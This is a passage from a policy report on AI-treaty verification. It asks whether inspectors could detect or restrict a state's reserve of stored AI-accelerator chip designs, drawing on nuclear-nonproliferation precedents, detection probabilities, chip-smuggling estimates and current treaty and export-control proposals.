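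Swiss investigators found more worrying files among the computer records of the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked for Khan. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, reported that the files included plans for warheads smaller and more advanced than the Chinese one, and small enough for missiles. The IAEA noted in September 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, which made it easier to use and pass on.

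The Swiss government decided in November 2007 to destroy the files, and the IAEA supervised the work. The decision was controversial in Switzerland because the files were also evidence in a criminal case. No one could establish how many copies Khan's other customers had received, and in 2009 it emerged that copies of some files had survived in the Swiss federal prosecutor's archive. The government had missed copies in its own offices, and foreign inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that a state had deleted a chip layout.

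### Section T and the Iranian archive

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further than the NPT. It limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges, which lengthened the country's breakout time, and it also included a short list, called Section T, of activities that could contribute to designing a nuclear explosive. Iran agreed not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate such devices. It accepted similar bans on explosively driven neutron sources and, unless the deal's joint commission approved a non-nuclear use, on certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras. The limits on enrichment were due to expire after some years, but Section T had no end date.

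Section T shows that governments can agree to restrict design work and even software, but compliance was hard to check. In 2017 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters that the agency's tools in this area were limited, because Section T didn't require Iran to make declarations or give access as other parts of the deal did. Russia disputed whether the IAEA had any role in checking it. Simulating an explosion takes an ordinary computer and a few specialists, so an inspector would have had to know where to look to find such work.

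The section also restricted only activities. It forbade Iran to acquire or use simulation models, but didn't require it to declare or destroy the records of its earlier work. Iran had kept many of these records. On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took about half a tonne of material. Israel counted 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 disks. Much of the material came from the crash programme that Iran had halted in 2003, and it included plans for an initial five warheads.

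The IAEA had known about the programme but not the archive. It had closed its investigation in December 2015 after finding that Iran's weapons work hadn't gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019) examined part of the archive for *The Iran Nuclear Archive* and concluded that the programme had got further than outsiders had generally believed.

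The archive can't show how much time stored files save, because Iran is not known to have built a weapon from them. Its discovery does show that a state keeping complete records of a forbidden project risks giving inspectors evidence against it. Information from the archive led inspectors to old sites that Iran hadn't declared, where in 2020 they took samples that contained traces of processed uranium. This risk would do less to deter states from keeping chip designs, since most layouts in a reserve would come from lawful products.

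### What the files leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that making a bomb takes more than documents. It also takes tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. American weapon designers told the two sociologists in interviews that computer models only approximate a nuclear explosion, and that learning how far to trust them takes years of real tests and work with experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if a whole generation stopped designing and testing, its successors would have to reinvent much of the work, so the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons even if every document survived.

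Countries with excellent information about the atomic bomb still needed years to build one. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. British scientists had helped to design the original at Los Alamos, yet after Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947, it took more than five years to test one. Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium during that time, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to missing skill.

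An American experiment suggests instead that capable newcomers can recreate a basic bomb design. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. In about three years they produced a design for an implosion bomb that experts considered workable. Nobody built it, so the experiment tested only the design step, which Baker calls relatively simple, and not how well they would have handled the manufacturing.

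Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead carried by American submarines, is better evidence on manufacturing because the same country made it twice. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989, then shut down the production facility. In 2000 the government decided to extend the life of the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the plant had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. These problems delayed the life-extension programme by at least a year and added $69 million to its cost.

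Engineers built a new facility and followed the old process, but they still couldn't get the material right. According to a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, one ingredient had originally contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and the modern plant removed it by cleaning the ingredient more thoroughly. The original workers hadn't written this down because they hadn't known that the impurity mattered.

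Remaking Fogbank was expensive, but the plant eventually succeeded. The United States still had its weapons laboratories, working warheads to examine and a large budget. A state without these advantages would probably have needed longer, and might have had the same trouble with several materials at once.

### The objection from complete layouts

A chip layout is a far more complete set of instructions than any weapon drawing. A shipyard working from a submarine drawing still has to make thousands of small decisions, and a machinist can't learn from a warhead drawing how plutonium behaves when it is cut. An accelerator's layout specifies every feature exactly, so no craftsman has to interpret it. Identical files sent to the same fab a year apart should produce practically identical chips. On this view, the history of tacit knowledge in weapons is of little use for understanding chips.

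The objection is right about the design, because a finished layout already contains the engineers' judgement. The fab doesn't need to know why they placed a circuit where they did. If nobody changes the file, most of the designers' tacit knowledge can be lost without affecting production. A layout is therefore better suited to long storage than the UG drawings or Libya's warhead documents were.

A chip's layout doesn't contain the fab's know-how, such as how long to etch each layer, how to tune each machine and what to do when the share of working chips suddenly drops. Even the fab's own records don't capture all of it. For this reason, Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy requires a new fab to reproduce an existing one down to the equipment settings, chemicals and piping, even where a difference seems harmless. Intel had the complete documentation and the original engineers, but still chose not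 to rely on its understanding of which details mattered.

Impurities can matter as much in a fab as they did for Fogbank. In January 2019, TSMC discovered that a faulty batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats the wafer, had ruined large numbers of wafers at one of its fabs. The company expected to lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter. This happened even though the customers' layouts were sound, and TSMC had experienced staff to trace the fault and a supplier to replace the chemical. A team restarting a fab after ten years might lack both the staff and the supplier.

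A layout is therefore close to a complete set of instructions only for a fab that still runs the right process. A fab that made phone chips throughout the treaty would keep most of the necessary skill, as Germany's shipyards did by building other ships. It would keep less of the skill needed for packaging, because phone chips aren't mounted beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a large piece of silicon. If the treaty had stopped that kind of packaging altogether, the first accelerator chips might come out of the fab working but be unusable until a packaging plant relearned how to join them to their memory.

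## Could inspectors detect a reserve?

Inspectors would probably not find a finished chip layout that nobody is working on. Iran's weapons archive was a store of untouched files, and inspectors closed their investigation without knowing it existed. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing engineers who keep a layout up to date, and a good chance of seeing a fab start to make the chip.

Detecting a reserve matters mainly when a treaty has stopped chip production, or allows only chips with built-in locks, and a state keeps a banned design ready for the day it leaves. Even then, keeping the files might not break the treaty. If so, inspectors would be looking for an early warning rather than a violation.

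### What each part of a reserve leaves behind

The table ranks the evidence from most to least visible, assuming that inspectors can enter the country's fabs and that some suppliers cooperate. The ranking is a judgement based on how chip companies work, since nobody has tried such an inspection.

| Part of the reserve | What inspectors could find | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Masks for the full chip | The order, the payment, the approvals and the masks | Hardly any, if the treaty bans the chip |
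| Test chips | Masks and wafers at a fab | Development of a lawful chip |
| Design staff | Job adverts, publications and people to interview | Another chip project |
| IP blocks | Suppliers' contracts, often for a named design | A lawful chip that needs the same block |
| PDK access | The fab's record of who received which version | A phone chip on the same process |
| EDA software | Vendors' records of renewals and requests for help | Almost any chip project |
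| Computing for simulation | Servers, cloud bills and emulators | Almost any chip project |
| Stored files | The files, if someone points to them | An ordinary company archive |

Stored files would be the hardest part of a reserve to detect because they need so little space. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes a finished layout as a file of several gigabytes, which would fit on a memory card. The complete record of a chip and its tests takes up several petabytes, or millions of gigabytes. An archive that would let engineers change the design therefore fills a hundred or more large hard drives, which still fit in a rack or two of ordinary storage.

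Software creates more records than an emulator does, because vendors rent most of it and each renewal adds a record, while an emulator creates one large record when the customer buys it. Three vendors dominate the market and so hold most of these records. The records show who may run a program but not what chip it is for. Requests for technical help could reveal more, because an engineer reporting a fault usually has to describe the circuit that caused it.

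Contracts for IP blocks can give inspectors more specific evidence. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 30% of the circuit code in most modern chips is new. The rest comes from older designs and outside suppliers. Most of these blocks would suit a phone chip as well as an accelerator, but phone chips don't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If a treaty had ended accelerator production, inspectors would have reason to ask why a company had licensed an interface for the newest HBM. The company might have a legitimate reason, since a few other kinds of chip also use HBM. A company that designs its own interfaces would have no such contract.

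Fabs closely control access to their PDKs. Wong and colleagues describe a tiered system in which the closest partners see early versions three or more years before production, while ordinary customers join at version 0.5, which includes data from the first test chips. The fab therefore knows which company has which version. A company that collected every new version would stand out if it never ordered wafers, but not if it also made phone chips on the same process.

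Simulating a chip design is hard to spot from outside. Running all the tests on a complex chip once can take thousands of core-hours, according to Wong and colleagues. A hundred servers with 100 processor cores each could do 10,000 core-hours in one hour and might draw about 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than that. Hardware emulators are easier to trace because Synopsys and Cadence dominate the market for them.

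Test chips and masks are physical objects that pass through a fab or mask plant. But test chips are common, and several customers often share one manufacturing run, so a small piece of an accelerator might go unnoticed. A full mask set is easier to notice. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed someone with experience in hardware manufacturing, who said that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because the company's software requires approvals and several layers of staff have to sign off.

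All these records are easiest to get when they belong to foreign suppliers, whose governments can ask for them without sending an inspector. A state with its own fab, software vendors and IP suppliers would hold almost all the records itself. Such a state could also make the best use of a reserve after leaving a treaty on its own, so the most useful reserves would tend to be the hardest to detect.

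### Storage and upkeep

Storing an archive that nobody touches requires no licence renewals, new process design kits (PDKs) or designers. Its traces date from when engineers designed the chip, which may have been before the treaty. Keeping the designs and tools up to date creates new traces for as long as the work continues.

A new generation of HBM comes out every 24 to 30 months, so a team that adapted its design to each one would do so four or five times in ten years. If inspectors had a 20% chance of noticing each round of this work, independently of the others, their chance of noticing at least one of four rounds would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The 20% is invented, but even a modest chance of detection adds up when the work repeats. A state that never updates its files avoids these repeated chances of detection, but its design goes out of date.

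### Ordinary chip design leaves the same evidence

Inspectors who notice chip design work would still have to determine whether it is for AI chips, because designing a phone chip leaves much the same traces. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much this similarity weakens the evidence for a reserve.

Suppose 10% of the states with a chip industry keep a banned accelerator design current. Inspectors look for some signal, such as a company renewing a full set of advanced design tools while hiring layout engineers. They see it in 50% of the states with a reserve and in 30% of those without. These figures are also invented. If *R* means that a state has a reserve and *S* that inspectors see the signal, then

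P(*R* | *S*) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.05 / 0.32 ≈ 16%.

In a group of 100 such states, 10 would have a reserve and 5 of those would show the signal. Of the 90 without a reserve, 27 would show it too. Inspectors who accused every state with the signal would be right 5 times and wrong 27 times. If a state doesn't show the signal, the probability that it has a reserve falls only from 10% to about 7%.

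Inspectors could combine several signals. Five signals as informative as this one would raise the probability to 59% if they were independent, but they wouldn't be. A company starting work on a large phone chip renews its licences, asks for the latest PDK, buys computing time and hires staff, all for the same reason. Five such signals might therefore be little more informative than one.

One signal that is rare in states without a reserve would help much more. If inspectors saw it in 50% of states with a reserve but only 2% of those without, seeing it would raise the probability that a state has a reserve from 10% to 74%. A licence for a new HBM interface during a production ban might be close to such a signal. Treaty rules could make other evidence more informative by requiring companies to declare what their design work is for.

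### What people could reveal

Engineers know what they are designing even when their software licences don't show it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues propose these methods for verifying how thousands of AI chips are used to train or run models, so applying them to chip design extends the proposal.

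Under the proposed whistleblower programme, companies would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Visits could all be the same length, so that an employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees would check their employer's declarations against what they know of the work. Even someone who had seen only a small part of a project might notice a false declaration. Rewards or asylum could encourage people to speak, and limits on the questions would protect trade secrets.

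Interviews could help reveal a reserve even if everyone interviewed wants to hide it, because people who are covering something up may contradict each other. Intelligence agencies could also look for evidence without the state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work.

Whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence are popular methods because they need little new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten find whistleblower protections in five of the eight proposals they compare, and interviews or human intelligence in four. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three methods unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Whistleblowers are also more useful if they can contradict something the state has declared, and a treaty that required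 no declarations about chip design would give them nothing to contradict.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, suggests tracking experts. It estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. That range may cover the leading chip designers but not everyone who could help update an old accelerator. A move between design teams is also ambiguous evidence, since the engineer may only have found a better job.

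AI may weaken all these methods by letting a smaller team keep a reserve current, which would leave inspectors with fewer people to interview. Baker and colleagues raise the same concern about AI development.

### A simple model of leaks

Suppose *N* people know a secret, and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in any year. If the people act independently and *p* never changes, the probability of at least one leak in *t* years is

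*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺᵗ.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a slightly more elaborate version of this model and estimates *p* from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. The estimates range from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million a year, a sixtyfold difference. The table applies both ends of the range to a reserve that lasts ten years.

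| Who knows | Chance of a leak at the lowest *p* | Chance at the highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people looking after an archive | 0.04% | 2% |
| 300 engineers keeping a design current | 1% | 52% |
| The same team, replacing 30 people a year | 2% | 67% |

The last row is higher because people who leave still know the secret. Grimes explains in *Correction* (2016) that when the number of people changes, the risk has to be added up over time. The ten-year total for that row is 4,500 person-years, compared with 3,000 for a team that never changes.

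The estimates of *p* could be too high or too low. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, which makes leaks seem more common than they are. But Grimes also deliberately used very high figures for the number of people involved, including all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, which makes each person seem less likely to leak.

It is also doubtful that team members decide independently whether to leak, because they share a culture, an employer and often an opinion of the work. Suppose half of all teams leak at the highest rate and half at the lowest. A team of 300 chosen at random then has a 27% chance of a leak in ten years, whereas putting the average rate into the formula gives 31%. Grimes also calls the model "memoryless" in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, meaning that a secret that has lasted nine years is as likely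 to come out in the tenth as it was in the first. But people may be more likely to speak up when they retire or when a government changes.

The biggest problem with applying the model is that Grimes's three cases involved conduct that staff could see was wrong. Engineers who believe they are lawfully maintaining an old design have nothing to report. They might mention the project openly in a job application, so inspectors could learn that the team exists. But perhaps only a few officials know that the government wants the design for use when it leaves the treaty, and the row for ten people is the better guide to whether that secret would get out.

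### A comparison with smuggled chips

Chip smuggling suggests that inspectors might miss a lot even when they are looking for physical objects. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had nonetheless brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power.

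Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It counted the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their deals, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the first estimate depends on assuming that outsiders detect about 25% of diverted chips. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible (a footnote says 60%) and bases its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

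Smuggled chips should be much easier to find than stored designs. They come in heavy servers that someone has to ship, and dealers have to look for customers. Investigators can also compare a company's purchases with its stock. The cloud company Megaspeed, for example, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may or may not have gone to China. Inspectors can't detect a copied chip layout this way, because the original stays where it was.

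For the same reason, inspectors could never finish searching for designs. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a treaty tracks every new chip, inspectors need to look for hidden chips only when the treaty begins. But engineers can copy an old layout or create a new one at any time, so a thorough search in the first year would be weak evidence that no designs were hidden in the fifth.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. American officials were enforcing export rules that China hadn't agreed to, and selling the chips inside China isn't illegal. A treaty member would have accepted the limits and probably some inspections. Epoch AI also notes that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. Inspectors who found a team updating a banned design might similarly trace its work back through old contracts and licence renewals.

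### Seeing production begin

Once a fab starts making accelerators, inspectors can count its output. Scher and Thiergart propose combining inspector visits, cameras, employee interviews and stock audits, which they think governments could set up in less than a year. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspectors could also check that a fab makes only authorised designs.

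If a treaty has banned accelerators altogether, inspectors could look for unusually large chips on the wafers. By the formula used earlier for chips per wafer, a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 of the largest processors but about 640 phone chips of 100 square millimetres each. An inspector could see the difference without knowing anything about the circuits. Size isn't conclusive, because some server processors are also large and some accelerators consist of many smaller pieces (AMD's MI455X has 12 separate logic chips). But the pieces still have to go to a packaging plant that joins them to HBM, so inspectors could look there too.

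The check is harder if the treaty allows accelerators with locks and bans those without, because the two may look identical from outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country examine the designs, then test randomly chosen chips to confirm that the fab followed them. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* describes how digital signatures could link a design file to its manufacturing records and the finished chip. The signatures would help inspectors confirm where a declared chip came from, but they wouldn't rule out the existence of other designs.

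Comparing a chip with its design is still difficult. Baker and colleagues list checking a scan of a chip's layout against its circuit code as an unsolved research problem. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues conclude that no single technique protects well enough against tampering between design and manufacture. They recommend combining several techniques and suggest that neutral third parties do the checking.

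Inspectors can also follow the chips after they leave the fab. In a chain of custody, each company records when it receives a chip or component and where it sends it next. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. If a fab made forbidden chips, the records of wafers, memory stacks and finished accelerators would stop matching unless staff at several companies falsified them together.

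Wafers spend three months or more in the fab, so inspectors who recognised the first ones on arrival would have at least that much warning before the chips were ready for packaging. But a state that leaves a treaty openly can send the inspectors home the same day, before it starts any wafers. Satellites might then show that the fab was still running, but not what it was making. Other governments would know the state had left but might not know whether it had a design ready.

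### What a clean inspection would be worth

Inspectors will often search and find nothing, and governments will want to know how far that should reassure them. If the prior probability of a violation is π and inspectors would detect it with probability *d*, then finding nothing lowers the probability to

π(1 − *d*) / (1 − π*d*),

assuming they raise no false alarms.

The chance that a search would find stored files, *d*, is probably very low. If *d* is 5% and the prior probability that a state has a reserve is 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers that probability only to 9.5%. An inspectorate should therefore not certify that a state has no banned designs, however thoroughly it has searched.

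Assuming a 59% chance that inspectors would notice at least one round of updates in ten years, finding no upkeep would lower a 10% prior to about 4%. That is useful, but it assumes that inspectors would recognise the work, and the calculation with Bayes' rule showed how easily they could mistake it for a phone project. They could reasonably report that they had found no sign of upkeep and list the companies and records they had been able to check.

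For production in a known fab, *d* might be 95% under a complete ban with good access, and that would cut the same prior to 0.6%. Inspectors could then say with some confidence that the fab wasn't making accelerators. They would have to be more cautious about missing locks. Their finding would also hold only until their last day inside.

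## What could a treaty limit, and what do current proposals cover?

A treaty could forbid states from keeping accelerator designs, but inspectors could almost never confirm that a state had deleted them. It could instead limit the work that keeps designs current, the software and masks that engineers need to use them, or the factories that turn them into chips. Most existing proposals focus on factories and finished chips, though the MIRI draft treaty also restricts some design work.

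### Chip design in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, belongs mainly in setting A, with the production ban of setting B as a fallback. Monitoring starts after engineers have finished the design, when a fab begins making processors or a memory plant begins making high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It continues through testing, packaging and assembly.

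The draft's controls on equipment don't clearly cover design tools either. The draft defines chip manufacturing equipment as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, and gives lithography and etching machines as examples. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same definition, and neither lists EDA software or IP blocks among its examples. Negotiators could complete the list in an annex, but design software isn't used for any of the four tasks in the definition, so they would probably have to change the wording to include it.

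The draft covers some design work through its limits on research. It restricts the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips", and a technical body would decide which of this work members must monitor and which they must prohibit. Members also may not help anyone with prohibited research, for example by providing "controlled tools". The draft doesn't define that term, so negotiators could add EDA software here more easily than to the list of equipment.

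The draft seems to allow a state to keep the layout of an existing accelerator, because storing a design isn't designing a better one. It is less clear whether engineers could update the layout. Moving an old design to a newer process or newer memory usually makes the chip faster or more efficient, so it could count as restricted research even if the engineers only wanted a fab to be able to make the chip. On this reading, a state could store its designs but would have to let them go out of date. The draft restricts this research because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide, a concern unrelated to breakout.

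The draft checks research through interviews, records of where researchers work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. These methods are meant mainly for AI researchers. The commentary suggests that members could also monitor chip designers and process engineers if they accept the cost, or monitor only chip manufacturers, which would cost less. The leading AI hardware companies employ about a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. Monitoring only the manufacturers would tend to miss a design team at a company like Nvidia, which has no fabs.

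A member that suspected a hidden design team could request a challenge inspection. The Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The earlier version required only a simple majority of a 15-member council.

The draft's measures against breakout also have gaps. The council may cap yearly production of AI chips to keep members from building up excess capacity, but the cap doesn't limit the machines that make them. A member could comply by running a large fab at a tenth of its capacity, then increase production after leaving the treaty.

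Monitoring of a chip plant can also end once inspectors have overseen its conversion to other work. A plant that switched to phone chips might then keep all its machines without further inspections, unless the technical body decided that it could still make AI chips. By contrast, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed 13 years of inspections at sites that had once produced the banned missiles, according to the MIRI draft's commentary.

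### Plan A and Krueger's proposal

Plan A, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, also belongs in setting A. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that it relies on how few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips and how few factories can make them. Both would be allowed to supply only licensed customers, and auditors would make sure that new chips went to monitored data centres. The plan therefore controls design companies as sellers of chips. Alexander mentions no rule about their stored layouts or software in this summary, although the plan has more than a dozen supplements on how to carry it out. Such a rule would achieve little while chip production continued.

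One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A preferred a variant that would slow AI mainly by heavily restricting the supply of computing power, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. This variant would also make a reserve more valuable than it is under Plan A, because new chips made by a state that left the treaty would be a larger share of the world's total.

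Krueger's proposal to dismantle the supply chain is an extreme form of setting B. Governments would compensate the owners and check that other countries had dismantled their supply chains too. Closing much of the AI hardware industry would end a lot of design work, but the proposal has no rule for the files that companies would leave behind. Governments might watch former industry workers to prevent a restart. They might then notice a team updating old designs, but probably not an untouched archive.

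Former chip designers would also need new jobs, and a secret project could hire them. The MIRI draft's commentary mentions a precedent for a gentler approach than surveillance: the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work.

None of the three proposals is built around compulsory locks on chips (setting C). The MIRI commentary mentions one optional version, in which new chips would stop working unless several countries kept approving them. If a country left the treaty, the others could disable its chips. That country could get around this by manufacturing new chips from an older, unlocked layout, and the commentary includes no measure against that.

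### What export controls show about restricting design tools

The United States has restricted exports of design software several times, which gives some evidence of what a treaty could achieve. In August 2022 the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for EDA software specially designed to turn circuit code into layouts for chips with gate-all-around transistors. In this new type of transistor, the electrode that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides. The H100 and other accelerators of the time used an older type, so the rule didn't affect the tools for designing them. A treaty that copied the rule would slow work on future chips but leave existing designs easy to maintain.

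The May 2025 restriction was much broader, because it covered EDA software for China in general. The department withdrew it in early July as part of a trade deal. China had provided about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's the year before. Synopsys later blamed weak sales of IP blocks partly on the restriction, which had disrupted new chip projects in China.

The episode showed that a government can cut off most of the world's supply of design software within days. But it ended well before most licences would have expired, so it didn't test how long chip designers could manage without renewals.

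Vendors don't always know, or admit, who their customers are. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university on a US export blacklist. The sales ran from 2015 to 2021, partly under another name for the university. Inspectors who relied on vendors' records would need to check them independently.

Remote access creates another gap. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US officials have not traditionally counted foreigners' use of software on a US server as an export, provided the users cannot download the software or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. A treaty that limited only deliveries of EDA software would have the same gap. But hosting could help prevent stockpiling, because a state that had only ever used the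 tools remotely would have no copy to keep, and the provider could end its access on the day it left the treaty.

In November 2026 the US government tightened its rules on chip manufacturing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mainly restricts data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also changes what fabs and packaging companies must assume about their customers' chips. If a designer isn't on an approved or authorised list, fabs and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres, unless they have evidence otherwise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

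The presumption dates from January 2025, when one way to overcome it was to show that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The H100's processor has 80 billion, while a leading phone chip of the same period has about 20 billion. Under this system, the government doesn't have to find the design file, because the fab must refuse to make the chip unless it has an export licence or good evidence that the chip is harmless.

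The US may have restricted EDA software again in 2026. *US Extends AI Export Controls to Chip Design Software* (Hart, 2026) describes a restriction announced that September but doesn't identify the rule, so the article is weak evidence that it exists.

All these controls restrict other countries. The United States can use them to deny EDA software to China, but not to limit its own use of Synopsys's or Cadence's software. A treaty that restricted design tools would therefore burden members that import them much more than members that make them, and the importers would have good reason to object.

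### Limits on the design files

No published proposal works out limits on stored chip designs in detail, so engineering facts and past agreements are the only basis for estimating what such limits would do.

A ban on holding accelerator designs would require companies and governments to delete their layouts, circuit code and test files. If everyone obeyed, a state leaving the treaty would have to design a chip from scratch, which usually takes one to three years. But the Khan network's files showed how hard it is to confirm that every copy is gone. The ban would also hurt lawful industry, because companies reuse most of their circuit code and an accelerator's files contain blocks they need for other chips.

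American law has a partial precedent for such a ban. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made data on manufacturing nuclear weapons secret by default, which can include data that private citizens produce. The MIRI draft's commentary cites the act as a precedent for restricting AI research, and notes that its constitutionality is unresolved. The precedent is only partial because the act keeps private people from spreading weapon designs but lets the government keep its own, while a treaty would have to make governments give up theirs too.

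Banning the upkeep of stored chip designs would be more practical than banning their possession. Like Section T of the Iran deal, a chip treaty could leave old records alone but forbid new work, such as moving an accelerator design to a new process or fitting it with new memory. If manufacturing processes kept changing, a stored layout would be out of date within a few years, and a state leaving the treaty would need 4 to 7 months to redo it. Inspectors would catch only some violations, but engineers would know the work was illegal and could report it. Companies designing similar but lawful chips, such as processors for scientific computing, would face more questions.

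A declaration rule would let companies keep their designs but require them to list each one. Companies could give inspectors a cryptographic hash of every file, a short code that anyone with the file can calculate but that doesn't reveal what the file contains. Moving a single wire would change the hash, so inspectors who found a layout at a fab could tell whether it exactly matched a declared one. Declarations would take companies little effort, but they wouldn't delay a breakout or rule out hidden copies. Their main benefit would be legal, because keeping an undeclared design would itself violate the treaty.

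Under an escrow rule, companies would deposit their designs with a neutral body and delete all other copies. They could encrypt the deposit and divide the key among five holders so that any three could open it but any two would learn nothing. Companies would then have a lawful way to preserve work they hoped to use again, and no good excuse for a private archive. Escrow would delay a breakout only if nobody had kept another copy. It would also put many of the world's best accelerator designs in one place, where a single theft could give a stockpile to a state that had none.

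### Limits on software, process design kits and masks

A treaty could require EDA licences much shorter than the usual two or three years and let vendors renew them only for declared projects. A state can choose when to leave a treaty, and if it left just after renewing a 24-month licence, it would have nearly two years to finish a design. Even if it left at a random moment, it would have a 71% chance of having the 7 months it might need to redo a layout. With three-month licences, it would never have that long.

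Vendors could run this system with the licence servers they already use, and inspectors could audit the records. Most of the burden would fall on companies making phone chips, since a late renewal or a political dispute could stop their work. The rule would not affect a finished layout that needed no changes. A state might also bypass the licence keys, develop its own tools or have AI write them.

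Controlling process design kits (PDKs) would achieve less. Phone and accelerator designers need the same design rules, so a fab that makes phone chips can't withhold them. The fab could tell inspectors who had received each kit, and could withhold the extra files for packages that contain HBM. These measures would hinder designers who depend on a foreign fab, but a state with its own fab would already have the complete kit.

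Masks are easier to control because they are physical objects. Inspectors could watch a plant destroy its accelerator masks and then check new orders. But this would delay a state that left the treaty by only the few weeks or months it takes to make another set. Destroying the masks would also do little harm to lawful industry, because nobody could legally use them under a production ban.

### Approval of every tape-out

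A treaty could forbid declared fabs from making masks for a new advanced chip until inspectors had approved it. The designer would explain what the chip was for, and inspectors would look at its size, transistor count and memory connections. The fab would keep a hash of the approved layout, and inspectors would later compare the layout with the masks and some finished chips. This comparison would require several methods, since Ilhan and colleagues found no single method sufficient.

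The rule would help while a state was still in the treaty, by making it hard to test a secretly developed accelerator in silicon. If the state later left, its first chips might contain undiscovered errors. The rule would not slow a state that had already left, because that state would no longer seek approval for what its fab made. It would also do nothing about designs that had already worked in silicon before the treaty.

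Reviewing every chip would be a huge job and would show inspectors some of the industry's most valuable secrets. TSMC alone made more than 11,000 different products for about 500 customers in 2024, though many were old designs or used older processes. A presumption like the one in the US foundry rule would reduce both problems. Small chips without HBM could pass automatically, and inspectors would question only the designers of the rest. A designer might split an accelerator into several small chips to avoid review, so packaging plants would need the same check.

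### Limits on memory and packaging

Under a production ban, limits on HBM would weaken a reserve with relatively little harm to other industries. Phone chips use neither HBM nor the packaging that joins it to a processor. If closed memory plants needed 18 months to reopen and make the first stacks, as in the earlier example, even a state with a perfect layout and a running fab would have processors 13 months before it had memory for them.

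Inspectors could check a limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the few plants that make it. US export rules already control HBM, so negotiators would have a definition to start from. Some network chips and scientific processors also use HBM, and their makers would need permits or substitutes.

A secret stockpile of memory would defeat the limit. A million accelerators with six stacks each need 6 million stacks. Each stack is only about a centimetre square and less than a millimetre thick, so without packing material they would all fit into a cubic metre. Inspectors would have little chance of finding such a stockpile, so they should count stacks as they leave the memory plants.

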